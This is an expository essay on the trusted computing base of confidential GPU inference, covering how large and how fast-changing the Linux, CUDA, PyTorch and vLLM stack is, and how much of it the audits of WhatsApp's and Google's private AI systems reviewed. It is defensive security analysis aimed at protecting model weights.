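# The size of the trusted computing base in GPU inference, and whether a small group can review it

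## What a trusted computing base is and who answers for it

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, firmware and software that a security property of a computer system depends on. If any part of the TCB fails or is malicious, the property can fail too, whereas faulty or malicious components outside it can't break the property. The term comes from US military computing of the 1970s. The TCB matters for AI because model weights, the billions of learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, can be stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, points out that a thief who has the weights needs little more than computing power and the model's architecture to run the model without restrictions. Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network cable, but not during inference (running the model), because the arithmetic needs the actual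 numbers. Some machine therefore has to hold the decrypted weights (the plaintext), and the practical question is which software on that machine could leak them and whether anyone has read it.

The idea of a trusted computing base (TCB) predates the term. The US Department of Defense (1985), in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (the "Orange Book"), traced it to a study that James P. Anderson's company produced for the Air Force in 1972. The study proposed a mechanism to check programs' attempts to access data. It had to resist tampering, run on every access, and be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness could be assured. Early versions were called security kernels. Nibaldi (1979), in a specification for the research contractor MITRE, then defined a TCB as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system", meaning a security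 kernel plus the trusted services around it.

The Orange Book kept the word "totality" but loosened the size requirement. To encourage commercial products, it applied the term TCB even to systems too large or complex to meet Anderson's third condition in full. In such a system the TCB might be the whole computer. According to the Orange Book, more code makes it harder to be confident that the protection always holds, and such complex systems had to go into the lower evaluation classes because they cannot be tested exhaustively. Class B3, one step below the top, required serious engineering effort to simplify the TCB and remove modules that protection did not need. It also required a team who thoroughly understood the implementation to analyse and test the source code and the compiled code. To qualify, a system had to show no design flaws in testing and only a few correctable implementation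 errors.

A trusted computing base (TCB) is whatever the system relies on, whether or not it can be analysed. A small TCB is desirable, but the definition doesn't require it, and designers have had trouble keeping TCBs small. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, wanted the security kernel to have a single job, keeping components apart as if they were on separate machines, so that verifiers could check the kernel and the trusted components independently. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, complained that kernels which perform all the trusted functions tend to be "rather large, complex, and unstructured". The computer scientist Butler Lampson, in a set of lecture slides, defined the TCB as "everything that security depends on" and advised keeping it small and simple. Lampson's list of its elements includes hardware, software and configuration,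 the last of which is easy to forget when counting lines of code.

### Trusted for what?

The boundary of a TCB depends on which security property it must protect. If a rented server runs a model in an environment isolated from the server's operator, the operator can still switch the machine off, so the operator's software belongs to the TCB for availability. As long as the isolation holds, that software is not part of the TCB for secrecy. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, guidance for running proprietary models on this kind of system, divides trust in the same way. Under it, the model owner relies on the platform operator for uptime and a correct launch, but does not let the operator see unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory.

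Code matters for the secrecy of weights if it can read them in plaintext and has some way to send data out. Both conditions should be read broadly. An operating system's kernel counts as able to read the weights because it can access the memory that holds them, even though it has no use for them. So does any program that can obtain the decryption key. A GPU kernel, a program such as a matrix multiplication that runs on the graphics processor, has no network connection, but it counts as able to send data out because other software forwards its results to users. The outgoing channel can be narrow. RAND gives the example of code that returns one weight when given its position, which looks harmless but could extract the entire model if someone ran it many times. A program that relays encrypted traffic may send enormous amounts of data and still be outside the TCB, because it never sees plaintext.

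### From encrypted storage to GPU memory

The isolation comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor's memory that hardware protects from access by even the host's operating system and its administrators. The hardware also disables debugging inside the TEE. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that protects an entire virtual machine. Here, "enclave" means the program or virtual machine running inside a TEE, along with everything loaded with it. A CVM is the convenient choice because the whole machine is already inside the boundary, but the drawback is that this includes the guest operating system and its services.

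*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design guide by Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When the processor side uses a CVM and the GPU has its own TEE, the guide's reference design works roughly as follows.

1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key inside a key management service, a server that holds keys and uses them only under set rules. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
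2. Engineers build the enclave image and compute hashes of it, short fingerprints that change if the image changes. Someone with authority over the key service enters the approved hashes in its policy.
3. The host launches the enclave, and hardware takes hashes of the boot process, the guest operating system and the workload.
4. The enclave fetches the encrypted weights through a relay program on the host, which handles only ciphertext.
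5. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys and puts the public one into an attestation document, a report of the hashes that the hardware signs. It sends this document to the key service with the wrapped data key.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones. If they match, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it back. This step is key release.
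7. The enclave decrypts the weights, which now exist as plaintext in the CVM's memory.
8. The enclave re-encrypts them for the GPU and passes them across, and the GPU decrypts them into its private memory.

The guest's software matters so much because of the seventh step. In the two-TEE design, the weights pass unencrypted through a general-purpose operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an alternative in which only the GPU can obtain the key and the host just forwards ciphertext.

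It's also worth being precise about the sixth step, which is only a comparison of hashes. Suppose the approved image contains a bug that lets a malformed request take over the inference server, the program that batches users' requests and runs the model. The hashes match, the hardware signs a truthful report, and the key service releases the key exactly as its designers intended. Attestation has established which code is running. Whether that code is safe is a question for the people who wrote it and, above all, for the people who put its hash on the approved list, because they are vouching for every author whose work went into the image. (Trust also sits in the vendors' firmware, in the tools that build the image, in the administrators who can edit the key policy, and in whatever stops an attacker from relaunching an old, flawed image that is still on the list.)

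### What the approvers have to vouch for

RAND sorted defences for weights into five security levels. Level 4 is meant to withstand attacks by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 (SL5) the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From level 4 up, RAND wants a TEE to secure the weights in use. The TEE must resist physical attack, generate the key that encrypts the weights and keep it inside, and run only "prespecified and audited signed code". That code may decrypt the weights, run inference and output the model's response. It must be unable to output the weights, the key, or anything else that does not come directly from the model.

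The condition on keys is stricter than the sequence above, where an outside service holds the wrapping key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret it as effectively requiring the key service to run inside the enclave, which would add more code that needs auditing.

RAND's condition specifies what the audited code may output, but not how to audit it. Other parts of the report indicate how demanding the audit should be. At level 3, code that accesses the weights should use as little outside code as possible. At level 4, an organisation should reduce the exposed surface until people can comprehensively review what remains, often by hand. RAND also thought that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because of their many dependencies, and that securing them or building an in-house replacement would take "a very significant effort". These are expert judgements drawn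 from interviews with 32 specialists, who agreed overwhelmingly that TEEs were worth pursuing but disagreed considerably about what else levels 4 and 5 require.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host, the network and the storage. The attacker can send the enclave hostile input through any of these, for example by posing as the server that the enclave's network software is trying to reach. They conclude that "any flaw in backend software" running in the enclave endangers it, and they name the Linux kernel, Docker (which packages programs with the files they need) and PyTorch (the most widely used library for neural networks). They recommend starting from an empty image, adding only the libraries that the enclave requires, and auditing those libraries. They also want every party whose secrets pass through the enclave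 to be able to audit its source code.

"Any flaw" is probably too strong if taken literally. A bug in a driver that never loads is no use to an attacker, and the guide includes no estimate of how many flaws in these packages an attacker could reach from outside. But a single reachable flaw in the guest kernel can undo the isolation that the hardware provides, because the attacker is then running code inside the guest.

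How good the audit has to be depends on who is attacking. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker most explicitly. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group with participants from AI labs, government and datacentre companies that wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the task with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. If only a tenth of them read source code for one year, they would spend 100 person-years searching, while the review team might be a handful of people with a release to approve.

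Under the draft, systems with direct access to the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves" that contain only the minimum necessary software, behind a physical limit on outbound data. All code must be tested and signed before it runs there, and nobody may write code interactively inside. The draft so far gives little detail about the testing. It cites an existing US government control on developer testing, whose general discussion mentions manual code review among other methods, but the guidance that Thiergart and colleagues add concerns counterfeit detection, component origins, configuration settings and physical inspection. That is understandable in a first version devoted to measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, but it gives the people who sign the code little instruction on how to review it, although they must plan for a very demanding adversary.

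### Three tasks that share the name "review"

Part of the difficulty is that "audited" can describe quite different work.

Reviewing the code often means looking for honest mistakes. For example, a programmer might forget to check the length of a field, which lets an attacker run code in the enclave by sending a crafted request. Nobody has tried to hide such mistakes, and automated tools and reports from other users of the same software can help find them. Removing only some of them is still useful because it leaves fewer for an attacker to find.

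A reviewer looking for planted flaws faces an opponent who is trying to hide them. The Orange Book's glossary defines a flaw as an error or oversight, and a trap door as a hidden mechanism that someone can trigger to get around the protection. A competent saboteur would want a trap door that looks like an ordinary flaw, so that it is hard to spot and easy to excuse. Partial success is much less useful against such an opponent, because catching 95% of accidental bugs does not show that a team has a 95% chance of catching a bug that an expert designed to get past it. Thiergart and colleagues count insiders and supply-chain compromise among the attacks to expect, so their threat model includes planted flaws.

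Another check is whether the code does only what it should. RAND's rule on outputs amounts to this, and the Department of Defense meant the same by a trusted portion that "works only as intended". Reviewers need a statement of what the code should do, and they must cover all of the code, because the claim is that no path leads from the weights to the outside except through the model's answers. Code can fail this check without a bug or sabotage. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights, which is its purpose. Approving functions one at a time is not enough either, because an attacker may combine individually authorised operations to extract data, as Thiergart and colleagues warn.

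The ordinary software for GPU inference consists of a guest operating system, GPU drivers, NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, PyTorch and an inference server, which together contain far more code than a few approvers can read. There are three main positions on how to handle this. The first is to keep the existing stack and audit it, which supporters favor because they think widely used code under sustained scrutiny is likely to be safer than new code. The second is to replace the stack with code small enough for a few people to read in full. The third is to accept that nobody will fully review the code and confine it so tightly that an attacker gains very little from a flaw inside the enclave.

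## The software in a GPU inference stack and its size

A request to a language model passes through about ten layers of software on its way to the GPU and back. Most of these layers can read the weights, and several are closed-source. In a common setup, a CVM runs Linux, uses an NVIDIA GPU and serves the model with vLLM, an open-source inference server.

Before any request arrives, guest firmware starts the virtual machine and loads the Linux kernel, which then loads NVIDIA's kernel-mode drivers. The host delivers the request as network packets, and the guest kernel reassembles them. The inference server (or a small web server in front of it) decrypts the request and checks its format. The inference server then splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that models work on, and groups the request with those of other users. The inference server vLLM is largely a Python program, so it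 also requires the Python interpreter and many third-party packages.

For each step of the model, vLLM calls PyTorch, which picks a GPU kernel for every operation. PyTorch has many GPU kernels of its own and takes others from NVIDIA's libraries, chiefly cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for other common neural-network operations. PyTorch and these libraries launch GPU kernels through the CUDA runtime and the CUDA user-mode driver, which write commands for the GPU. The kernel-mode driver sets up the memory, command channels and encryption keys that those two layers need. On the GPU, firmware on several small processors manages memory and helps check and decrypt what arrives. The GPU kernel then multiplies the request's numbers by the weights, and the result goes back up through the same layers. A model too big for one GPU also needs software that moves intermediate results between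 GPUs and configures the switches connecting them.

| Layer | Job | Can it read plaintext weights? | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest firmware | Starts the virtual machine | Not at boot, when there are none, but it can alter what loads next | Often open; the cloud provider may use its own build |
| Linux kernel | Manages memory, network, disks and processes | Yes | Open |
| NVIDIA kernel-mode drivers | Set up GPU memory, channels and keys | Yes | Open |
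| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | Send data and commands to the GPU | Yes | Closed |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Supply fast GPU kernels | Yes | Closed |
| PyTorch | Turns the model into GPU operations | Yes | Open |
| Python and its packages | Run the server and handle data formats | Yes, if they share a process with the weights | Mostly open |
| Inference server | Batches requests and runs the model | Yes | Open (vLLM) |
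| GPU firmware | Boots and manages the GPU | Yes, or it controls the hardware that can | Closed |
| Multi-GPU software | Moves data between GPUs and configures switches | The data-moving library can | Partly open |

"Yes" covers any code that could read the weights, needed or not. A Python package that only formats dates counts if it runs in the process that loads the weights, because Linux doesn't stop it from reading that process's memory.

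### What outsiders could learn about the closed parts

The closed layers include the code that sends weights to the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys 2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to work out from the outside how NVIDIA's confidential computing mode operates. They ran CVMs with an H100 GPU, added logging to the open kernel-mode drivers, and loaded modified libraries to see what the closed CUDA software called. They then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

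The kernel-mode driver carries signed firmware images for the processor that manages the GPU, and a separate security processor checks the signatures before the firmware runs. The driver and the GPU then agree on a master secret, and on an H100 they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Because NVIDIA typically ships the firmware images with its drivers, a driver update can also replace closed firmware inside the TCB.

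This traffic takes six paths between the guest and the GPU, all through memory that the host can read. The researchers could follow the data on five of these paths and found weaknesses of varying seriousness. For example, they decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GPU's management processor. The contents of the commands were encrypted, but most of the bookkeeping data around them was not, so a malicious host could see when commands ran and might reorder, repeat or drop them. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA. None of the leaks they describe exposed model weights.

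CUDA uses the sixth path, which matters most for weight theft because it carries the weights. Gu and colleagues, who are outside researchers, could determine less about this path than about any other, and marked it "unknown" for both secrecy and integrity. They saw the user-mode driver fetch two sets of keys and call OpenSSL, a general-purpose encryption library, to encrypt data. They could only infer the rest from what the design ought to protect, and they labelled the result "reasoned speculation".

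The firmware was even harder to analyze. In a talk, NVIDIA said that one processor handles attestation and switches on confidential mode, but in its patents it assigned both jobs to another. The researchers couldn't determine which was right, though they thought it made no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. They also read the GPU's entire window of control registers from the host, about 4.2 million positions. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published specifications for its control registers, so outsiders can't easily judge whether leaving these visible is harmless.

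The GPU signs an attestation report containing up to 64 hashes of its firmware and settings, and a program in the guest compares them with reference values from NVIDIA. As with the guest's own hashes, a match only identifies the code, and the approvers can't review that code themselves without the source. A large customer might get access to source code under a private agreement. That would help, but it would also give the approvers more to read.

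The test machine allowed only one GPU per CVM, so the researchers relied on NVIDIA's documents to discuss larger set-ups. A newer mode lets one CVM use several H100s, but it encrypts only the traffic between CPU and GPU, leaving data on the links between GPUs unencrypted for speed. NVIDIA was expected to start encrypting those links with its Blackwell chips.

### Counting the Linux kernel

Linux is the easiest layer to measure because anyone can download it, but even its size depends on how it is counted. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports a count by the news site Phoronix on 1 November 2026, just before the first test version of Linux 7.4. The source tree had 41.6 million lines, of which 31.4 million were code and the rest were comments and blank lines.

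Phoronix used the line-counting program cloc. A blogger, sk, ran cloc and three other programs on one copy of the earlier 7.2 test version and got totals from 40.4 to 43.2 million lines (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). Most of the difference came from hardware description files that cloc doesn't recognise by default. The highest figure was a raw count of every line in every file, including documentation.

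Treating the whole tree as part of the TCB is a much larger error than the 7% disagreement between tools. About 6.35 million lines belong to AMD's graphics drivers, which a guest with NVIDIA GPUs has no reason to load. Much of the rest supports other hardware that a cloud machine will never have. Some lines also take more thought to review than others. One of the programs sk used estimates complexity by counting branches, the points where a program can take more than one path. C header files made up 26% of the kernel's code lines but only 2.5% of its branches, since they consist mostly of definitions.

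So a reviewer of the guest kernel would have to read at most 31.4 million lines, and probably far fewer. A useful figure would include only the kernel code that the builder compiles into the enclave image, which depends on the kernel's configuration.

### What one inference run used

The most detailed measurements of the libraries above the kernel come from Negativa-ML, a tool that finds and removes code a given workload doesn't use. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) describe the tool in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* and test it on ten workloads in four machine-learning frameworks. The relevant workload here is vLLM 0.6.3 answering a manually entered prompt with the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on a small T4 GPU.

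This run loaded 170 shared libraries (files of compiled code that programs load when they start), totaling 3,884 MB. They contained 724 MB of CPU code in about 873,000 functions and 1,901 MB of GPU code in 7,690 "elements". An element is a package containing a file of compiled GPU kernels for one GPU architecture, roughly one generation of chips. PyTorch's main GPU library took up 861 MB, of which 747 MB was GPU code and 43 MB was CPU code.

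The tool worked in four steps.

1. It ran the workload and recorded which CPU functions the program called. For GPU code, it intercepted a CUDA function named cuModuleGetFunction, which software on the CPU must call with a GPU kernel's name before launching that kernel. One call per kernel is enough however often the kernel runs, so the interception was fairly cheap.
2. It found the elements that contained the recorded kernels. A GPU kernel can also launch another one without involving the CPU, and the interception misses those launches. But the compiler puts both kernels in the same file, so keeping the whole element keeps both.
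3. It overwrote the unused functions and elements with zeros.
4. Zhang and Ali-Eldin ran the workload again on the reduced libraries and checked that the output was essentially the same.

The Llama 2 run did not need 93% of the functions or 97% of the GPU elements. Zhang and Ali-Eldin repeated the analysis on an H100, then with nine other language models, each spread over eight A100s. The last column gives the typical result for those nine.

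| vLLM libraries (share removed) | One T4 | One H100 | Eight A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total file size | 3,884 MB (48%) | 4,068 MB (47%) | 3,790 MB (54%) |
| CPU code | 724 MB (68%) | 726 MB (66%) | 650 MB (70%) |
| CPU functions | 873,000 (93%) | 872,000 (93%) | 837,000 (93%) |
| GPU code | 1,901 MB (72%) | 2,104 MB (68%) | 1,910 MB (84%) |
| GPU elements | 7,690 (97%) | 7,692 (89%) | 7,587 (85%) |

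The figure for CPU functions hardly changes, but the share of GPU elements removed is lower on the larger machines. Zhang and Ali-Eldin suggest that spreading a model over several GPUs uses more kernels. That may be part of the reason, but the share was also lower on a single H100, so the type of chip probably matters too.

Most of the unused GPU code was compiled for other chips. Library developers include kernels for many GPU architectures so that one download works on all of them, and one PyTorch library had versions for six. In the Llama 2 run on the T4, about 6,600 of the removed elements (89%) were for other architectures, and about 830 fitted the T4 but went unused. About 230 elements remained.

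An element for the wrong architecture can't load into the GPU's memory, so removing it is safe whatever users send. Removing the 830 elements that fitted the chip may not be safe, because the test showed only that one prompt didn't need them.

### Unused code that an attacker can still reach

An attacker can probably reach more than 7% of the functions, because the trace covered only a single prompt with no other requests in the batch. That run probably never used the code that handles malformed requests, cancelled connections, exhausted memory or unusual settings, and attackers look for inputs that trigger rarely used code. If a server accepts images as well as text, for example, a trace of text prompts would list the image decoder as unused, but anyone could reach it by sending a picture.

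Overwriting the decoder with zeros removes that opening, but legitimate users who send pictures would then get an error or crash the server. Anyone debloating a production service therefore needs a much broader set of test requests, which may reduce the savings. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared the parts of PyTorch's main GPU library that five workloads used. For each pair of workloads, they divided the number of items both used by the number that either used. The result for CPU functions was at least 0.73 for every pair, but for GPU kernels it was only 0.07 or 0.08 between Llama 2 and each of the others. Much of the same CPU code might therefore serve many models, while each kind of model would need a new trace to identify its GPU kernels.

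Debloating still left roughly 61,000 functions, 230 MB of CPU code and 530 MB of GPU code. These figures exclude the guest kernel, the GPU's firmware and all Python code. They are also for software versions from 2024, so they are a better guide to proportions than to the size of a current installation.

### Which measure to use

Lines of source code are the natural unit for planning a review because people read source. But nobody can count the lines in closed libraries without NVIDIA's cooperation, and counts for open libraries include code that never reaches the machine.

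Counting compiled functions also works on closed-source libraries, and it includes only code that is in the image. But it can overstate how much source a reviewer would have to read, because a C++ compiler often generates many near-identical functions from one template. The 873,000 functions therefore don't correspond to 873,000 separate pieces of source.

Sizes in bytes are available for everything, including firmware, but they are the worst guide to review effort. A GPU kernel compiled for six architectures takes up about six times the space of one copy, but a reviewer may need to read only one source file. A change can also affect bytes and counts very differently. In the T4 run, Negativa-ML removed 97% of the GPU elements but only 72% of the GPU code by size, because the remaining elements were much bigger than average.

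Reachable code is closest to what an attacker cares about, and it is the hardest to measure. Tracing gives a lower bound, since it misses whatever the tests didn't trigger. Analysing every call the code could make gives an upper bound, which tends to be far too high for a language like Python, where programs often choose which function to call only as they run. The amount of reachable code also depends on the attacker's position. A remote user can send only requests, whereas a malicious host can also tamper with network packets, disk contents and the memory the guest shares with the GPU.

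A saboteur who controls a Python package can make its code run as soon as the server imports it, without any hostile request, and a shared library can likewise run code when it loads. Reachability from outside is therefore the wrong measure for planted flaws, and reviewers who worry about sabotage must consider everything the image loads, plus the tools that built it. So must reviewers who have to confirm that code does only what it should, as RAND's rule on outputs requires. The 93% figure helps either group only if someone removes the unused code.

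### How fast the code changes

Any count or review applies to only one version, and the open layers change quickly. vLLM is one of these layers, and its *Release v0.28.0* alone lists 584 commits (recorded changes) from 270 contributors, 76 of whom were new to the project.

Linux changes faster, and the pace has increased. Version 6.15, released in May 2025, had 14,612 changes from 2,068 developers (Corbet 2025, *Development statistics for the 6.15 kernel*). Version 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, had 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors (Vaughan-Nichols 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*). Versions come out about nine weeks apart, so 7.3 averaged roughly 300 changes a day.

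The next version, 7.4, started even faster. Developers submit most new work during a "merge window" of about two weeks at the start of each cycle. According to Slashdot, 7.4's window brought in 19,671 commits, against 16,267 for 7.3 and between 12,000 and 14,000 for most versions in the preceding year. The source tree also had about 900,000 more lines of code in November 2026 than in the 7.2 test version four months earlier, as counted by cloc.

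AI accounts for part of the increase. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 networking patches queued for the next release looked like low-priority AI-driven fixes and tidying, as Vaughan-Nichols reports. He described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed", even though they use several AI models to help with review. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, suggested AI might not be the only reason for the rush into 7.4. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, notes that people also expect 7.4 to be the next long-term release, a version that receives fixes for years.

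Raw commit counts, like line counts, overstate the work of approving an enclave image. About a third of the first 7.3 test patch was new AMD graphics code, mostly hardware definitions, and a reviewer of an NVIDIA guest could skip all of it. Staying on a long-term release also avoids most new features. But the approvers can't freeze the image, because some changes fix security holes, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the hole was. They have to keep picking out the relevant fixes, reviewing them and approving a new hash each time, or they will keep releasing the key to an image with known flaws.

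## The case for keeping the standard stack and auditing it

Supporters of the standard stack point first to the checking that others have already done. Companies run Linux, PyTorch and vLLM on many kinds of machines and under varied loads, so a bug that one team never triggers often turns up elsewhere, and everyone gets the fix. A lab that writes a private replacement has to find every bug itself, because no outsider runs the software. Secrecy probably wouldn't make up for the lack of outside testing, since the attackers assumed at level 5 may well steal the source code and study it.

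WhatsApp's Private Processing system provides some examples. It runs a language model inside CVMs to summarise users' messages, and it is meant to keep those messages secret even from engineers at Meta, which owns WhatsApp. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports on an audit of the system by the security company Trail of Bits. The auditors found that the model servers loaded weights from a file format that can also carry executable code. Meta solved this by moving to vLLM, which doesn't load models from such files. Meta fixed another flaw, in how the guest started up, with boot firmware based on Project Oak, an open-source project that Google also uses in its private AI service. To find risky drivers, the auditors recommended smatch, a code-analysis tool with a check that marks where the Linux kernel reads data supplied by the host. Engineers working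 on Intel's CVM technology had written that check. A lab with its own operating system and inference server would have had to produce equivalents of all three.

Running unmodified software also makes confidential inference practical. A CVM boots an ordinary operating system, and ordinary CUDA programs can use a GPU in confidential mode. An organisation that already serves models can therefore move them into enclaves without first rewriting its serving software.

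On this view, a few people can audit the standard stack even though they can't read all of it. They can closely read the code that handles input from outside the enclave, such as users' requests, model files and the devices the host attaches, and check the configuration that decides which code is active. After that, they need to read only the changes since the last approved version.

When a user's phone sets up an encrypted connection to Meta's WhatsApp system, it has to check the CVM's attestation, which ordinary encryption libraries don't do. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, another audit of the system, explain that Meta put the attestation inside an object formatted like an ordinary web certificate. Its engineers could then use the standard libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS unmodified, adding only a custom function to check the certificate.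 A reviewer who trusts the libraries can concentrate on that function and on the code that produces the attestation.

Configuration checks can save even more reading. Hess and colleagues used smatch and noticed that Meta's guest kernel included a driver for a hardware switch that a CVM doesn't appear to need. Disabling a driver takes much less work than reviewing it. Meta was also planning to package its applications separately from the base CVM image, so that reviewers would not have to re-examine one when the other changed.

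### Two audits of WhatsApp's system

Meta commissioned both audits before launch. Phones send messages to an "orchestrator" CVM, which passes them to a second CVM where an H100 GPU runs the summarising model. A third CVM, which also has a GPU, runs another model that checks the summary.

Bakos Lang and colleagues at the security company NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing the system in the first half of 2025, mainly by reading source code. Their scope included the overall design, encryption, attestation checks, configuration of the CVMs and GPUs, logging, and Meta's own orchestrator and inference services. They reported 21 findings, rating three as medium risk and the rest lower.

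Trail of Bits assigned six consultants to the system in February 2025, for 12 engineer-weeks in total. They spent two of those weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure as Meta had deployed it, and four on the application code and CVM images. They read code, ran the CVMs under modified host software, and sent automatically generated inputs to the interfaces between host and guest. Of their 28 findings, they rated 8 high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational.

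The eight high-severity findings are the best evidence for the auditing approach.

- In two cases the guest trusted data from the host that attestation did not cover. One involved a settings file and the other involved tables describing the machine's hardware. Either could have let a malicious host take control inside the CVM while the hashes still matched the approved ones.
- The CVMs switched on the GPU's confidential mode but did not verify the GPU's attestation, so they could not tell a genuine GPU from an impostor.
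- Three findings concerned the CPU's attestation. Phones accepted old attestations, relied on the firmware's own report of its patch level, and could not tell whether the processor was one that Meta physically controlled.
- Phones did not check which part of the public log of approved software an approval came from.
- The build process allowed a single engineer to change a compiled component with no second person reviewing the change and no lasting record of it.

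Meta fixed six of these and partly fixed the other two, which were the physical control of processors and the build process. Across all 28 findings, Meta resolved 16, partly resolved 4 and left open 8 that were all of low or informational severity. Of NCC Group's 21 findings, Meta fixed 16, including all three rated medium. It accepted the risk of four more and left one unfixed because of planned development. One accepted risk was that the model server's programs lacked security hardening, which makes bugs harder to exploit.

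The eight high-severity findings were mostly mistakes in how Meta had connected standard parts and checked what came from outside, and none was a coding error deep inside Linux, CUDA or PyTorch. Reviewers can find such mistakes without reading the parts themselves. Trail of Bits wrote in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that testing the system with misbehaving components could have caught many of the issues, and that it expected other TEE deployments to repeat them. A lab that copied this programme for its own enclaves would probably find serious flaws at a modest cost.

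An audit would probably also miss some flaws, as a comparison of the two lists of findings suggests. Both teams examined a settings file that attestation did not cover. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group saw a risk that someone could alter network addresses and port numbers unnoticed, and rated it low. Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits found that the same file could make the CVM run an attacker's code, and rated it high. The teams also disagreed about the missing check on firmware patch levels, which NCC Group rated low and Trail of Bits high. NCC Group found that the host could attach working network interfaces to the CVM, which might have let data out, but this isn't among Trail of Bits' 28 findings. The firms use different rating scales, so their severity counts are not directly comparable. But scale alone doesn't explain their different ratings of the settings file, because Trail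 of Bits recognised a consequence that NCC Group did not report.

### The audit of Google's system

Google's Private AI Compute sends requests from phones to large models in Google's datacentres and makes a similar promise of privacy. It is weaker evidence about GPU stacks because the models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, surrounded by much of Google's internal infrastructure. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes NCC Group's review, in which ten consultants spent 100 person-days. They divided the time as follows.

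| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
| Cryptography of the connection library, and the attestation and encryption between servers | 20 |
| The server that phones connect to, the relay that hides users' network addresses, the log of approved programs, and limits on outbound connections | 44 |
| Writing and reviewing the public report | 15 |

The consultants spent 64 person-days reviewing selected components in detail. The scope excluded the phone apps and the platform based on AMD's CPU isolation. Their architecture review covered the software that serves the models, and they checked its crash-reporting settings and outbound connections, but they did not list a review of its source code.

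The consultants made 11 findings, three rated medium severity and none higher. Two of the medium findings would have let an attacker exhaust a program's memory or other resources, which threatens availability rather than secrecy. The third was that request timing might reveal which user had sent a request. The lower-rated findings included weak checking of phones' certificates and a connection protocol that did not verify a full record of its own messages. The report lists all 11 as "Reported", so it doesn't confirm any fixes. Google told NCC Group that it was working on the two resource problems, and argued that traffic from many users already makes the timing attack difficult.

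The consultants reviewed some parts of the system much more closely than others. They read the full code of the server that phones connect to, and praised it for doing no more than its job required. Their only finding there was the one about phones' certificates. They gave a "light-touch review" to more than 370 internal services that the system was allowed to contact. They had limited background on what each service did, and some of the links to interface definitions returned nothing. To check that crashing programs did not save users' data, they watched over a shared screen as Google's staff crashed the programs. Reviewers employed by the lab itself would have better access but be less independent.

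Google says an external auditor has validated that its "system design" meets strict guidelines, and calls this a foundational step. That description is fair if it is read as covering only the design. Outside review has also continued. Trail of Bits lists a September 2026 audit of Private AI Compute's "Secure Server-Side Memory" on its page for another review, *Google Longfellow* (2025).

### How much of the stack the auditors read

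None of the three teams claimed to have read everything. The layers that take up most of the trusted computing base fared as follows.

| | NCC Group on WhatsApp | Trail of Bits on WhatsApp | NCC Group on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest kernel | Configuration and hardening | Configuration and interfaces with the host | CPU isolation platform excluded |
| GPU driver and CUDA | GPU configuration; outside code excluded | Excluded as third-party software | Not applicable (TPUs) |
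| Model-serving code | Meta's own services; outside code excluded | Meta's own servers; no comprehensive analysis of the open-source Llama software | Architecture and some configuration |
| Encryption libraries | Standard libraries assumed sound | Versions checked for known flaws | Google's connection library reviewed; its server-to-server protocol excluded |

Counting five days to a week, the two WhatsApp audits took about 175 person-days. If the guest kernel used only a twentieth of the 31.4 million lines of code in Linux, each auditor would have had to read about 9,000 lines a day to cover it in that time, with no time left for the phone apps, the attestation checks or anything else.

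All the serious findings were in Meta's integration work, but that is where the auditors looked, so the findings are little evidence about the rest of the stack. For instance, the auditors reported no new memory-safety bug in NVIDIA's driver, but they didn't review the driver. The move to vLLM removed a known problem and made more of the source code public, but it also brought a large new program into the CVM. Trail of Bits confirmed that the original problem was gone, but its follow-up took only five engineer-days for all the fixes, and it said the follow-up was not a comprehensive analysis of the system.

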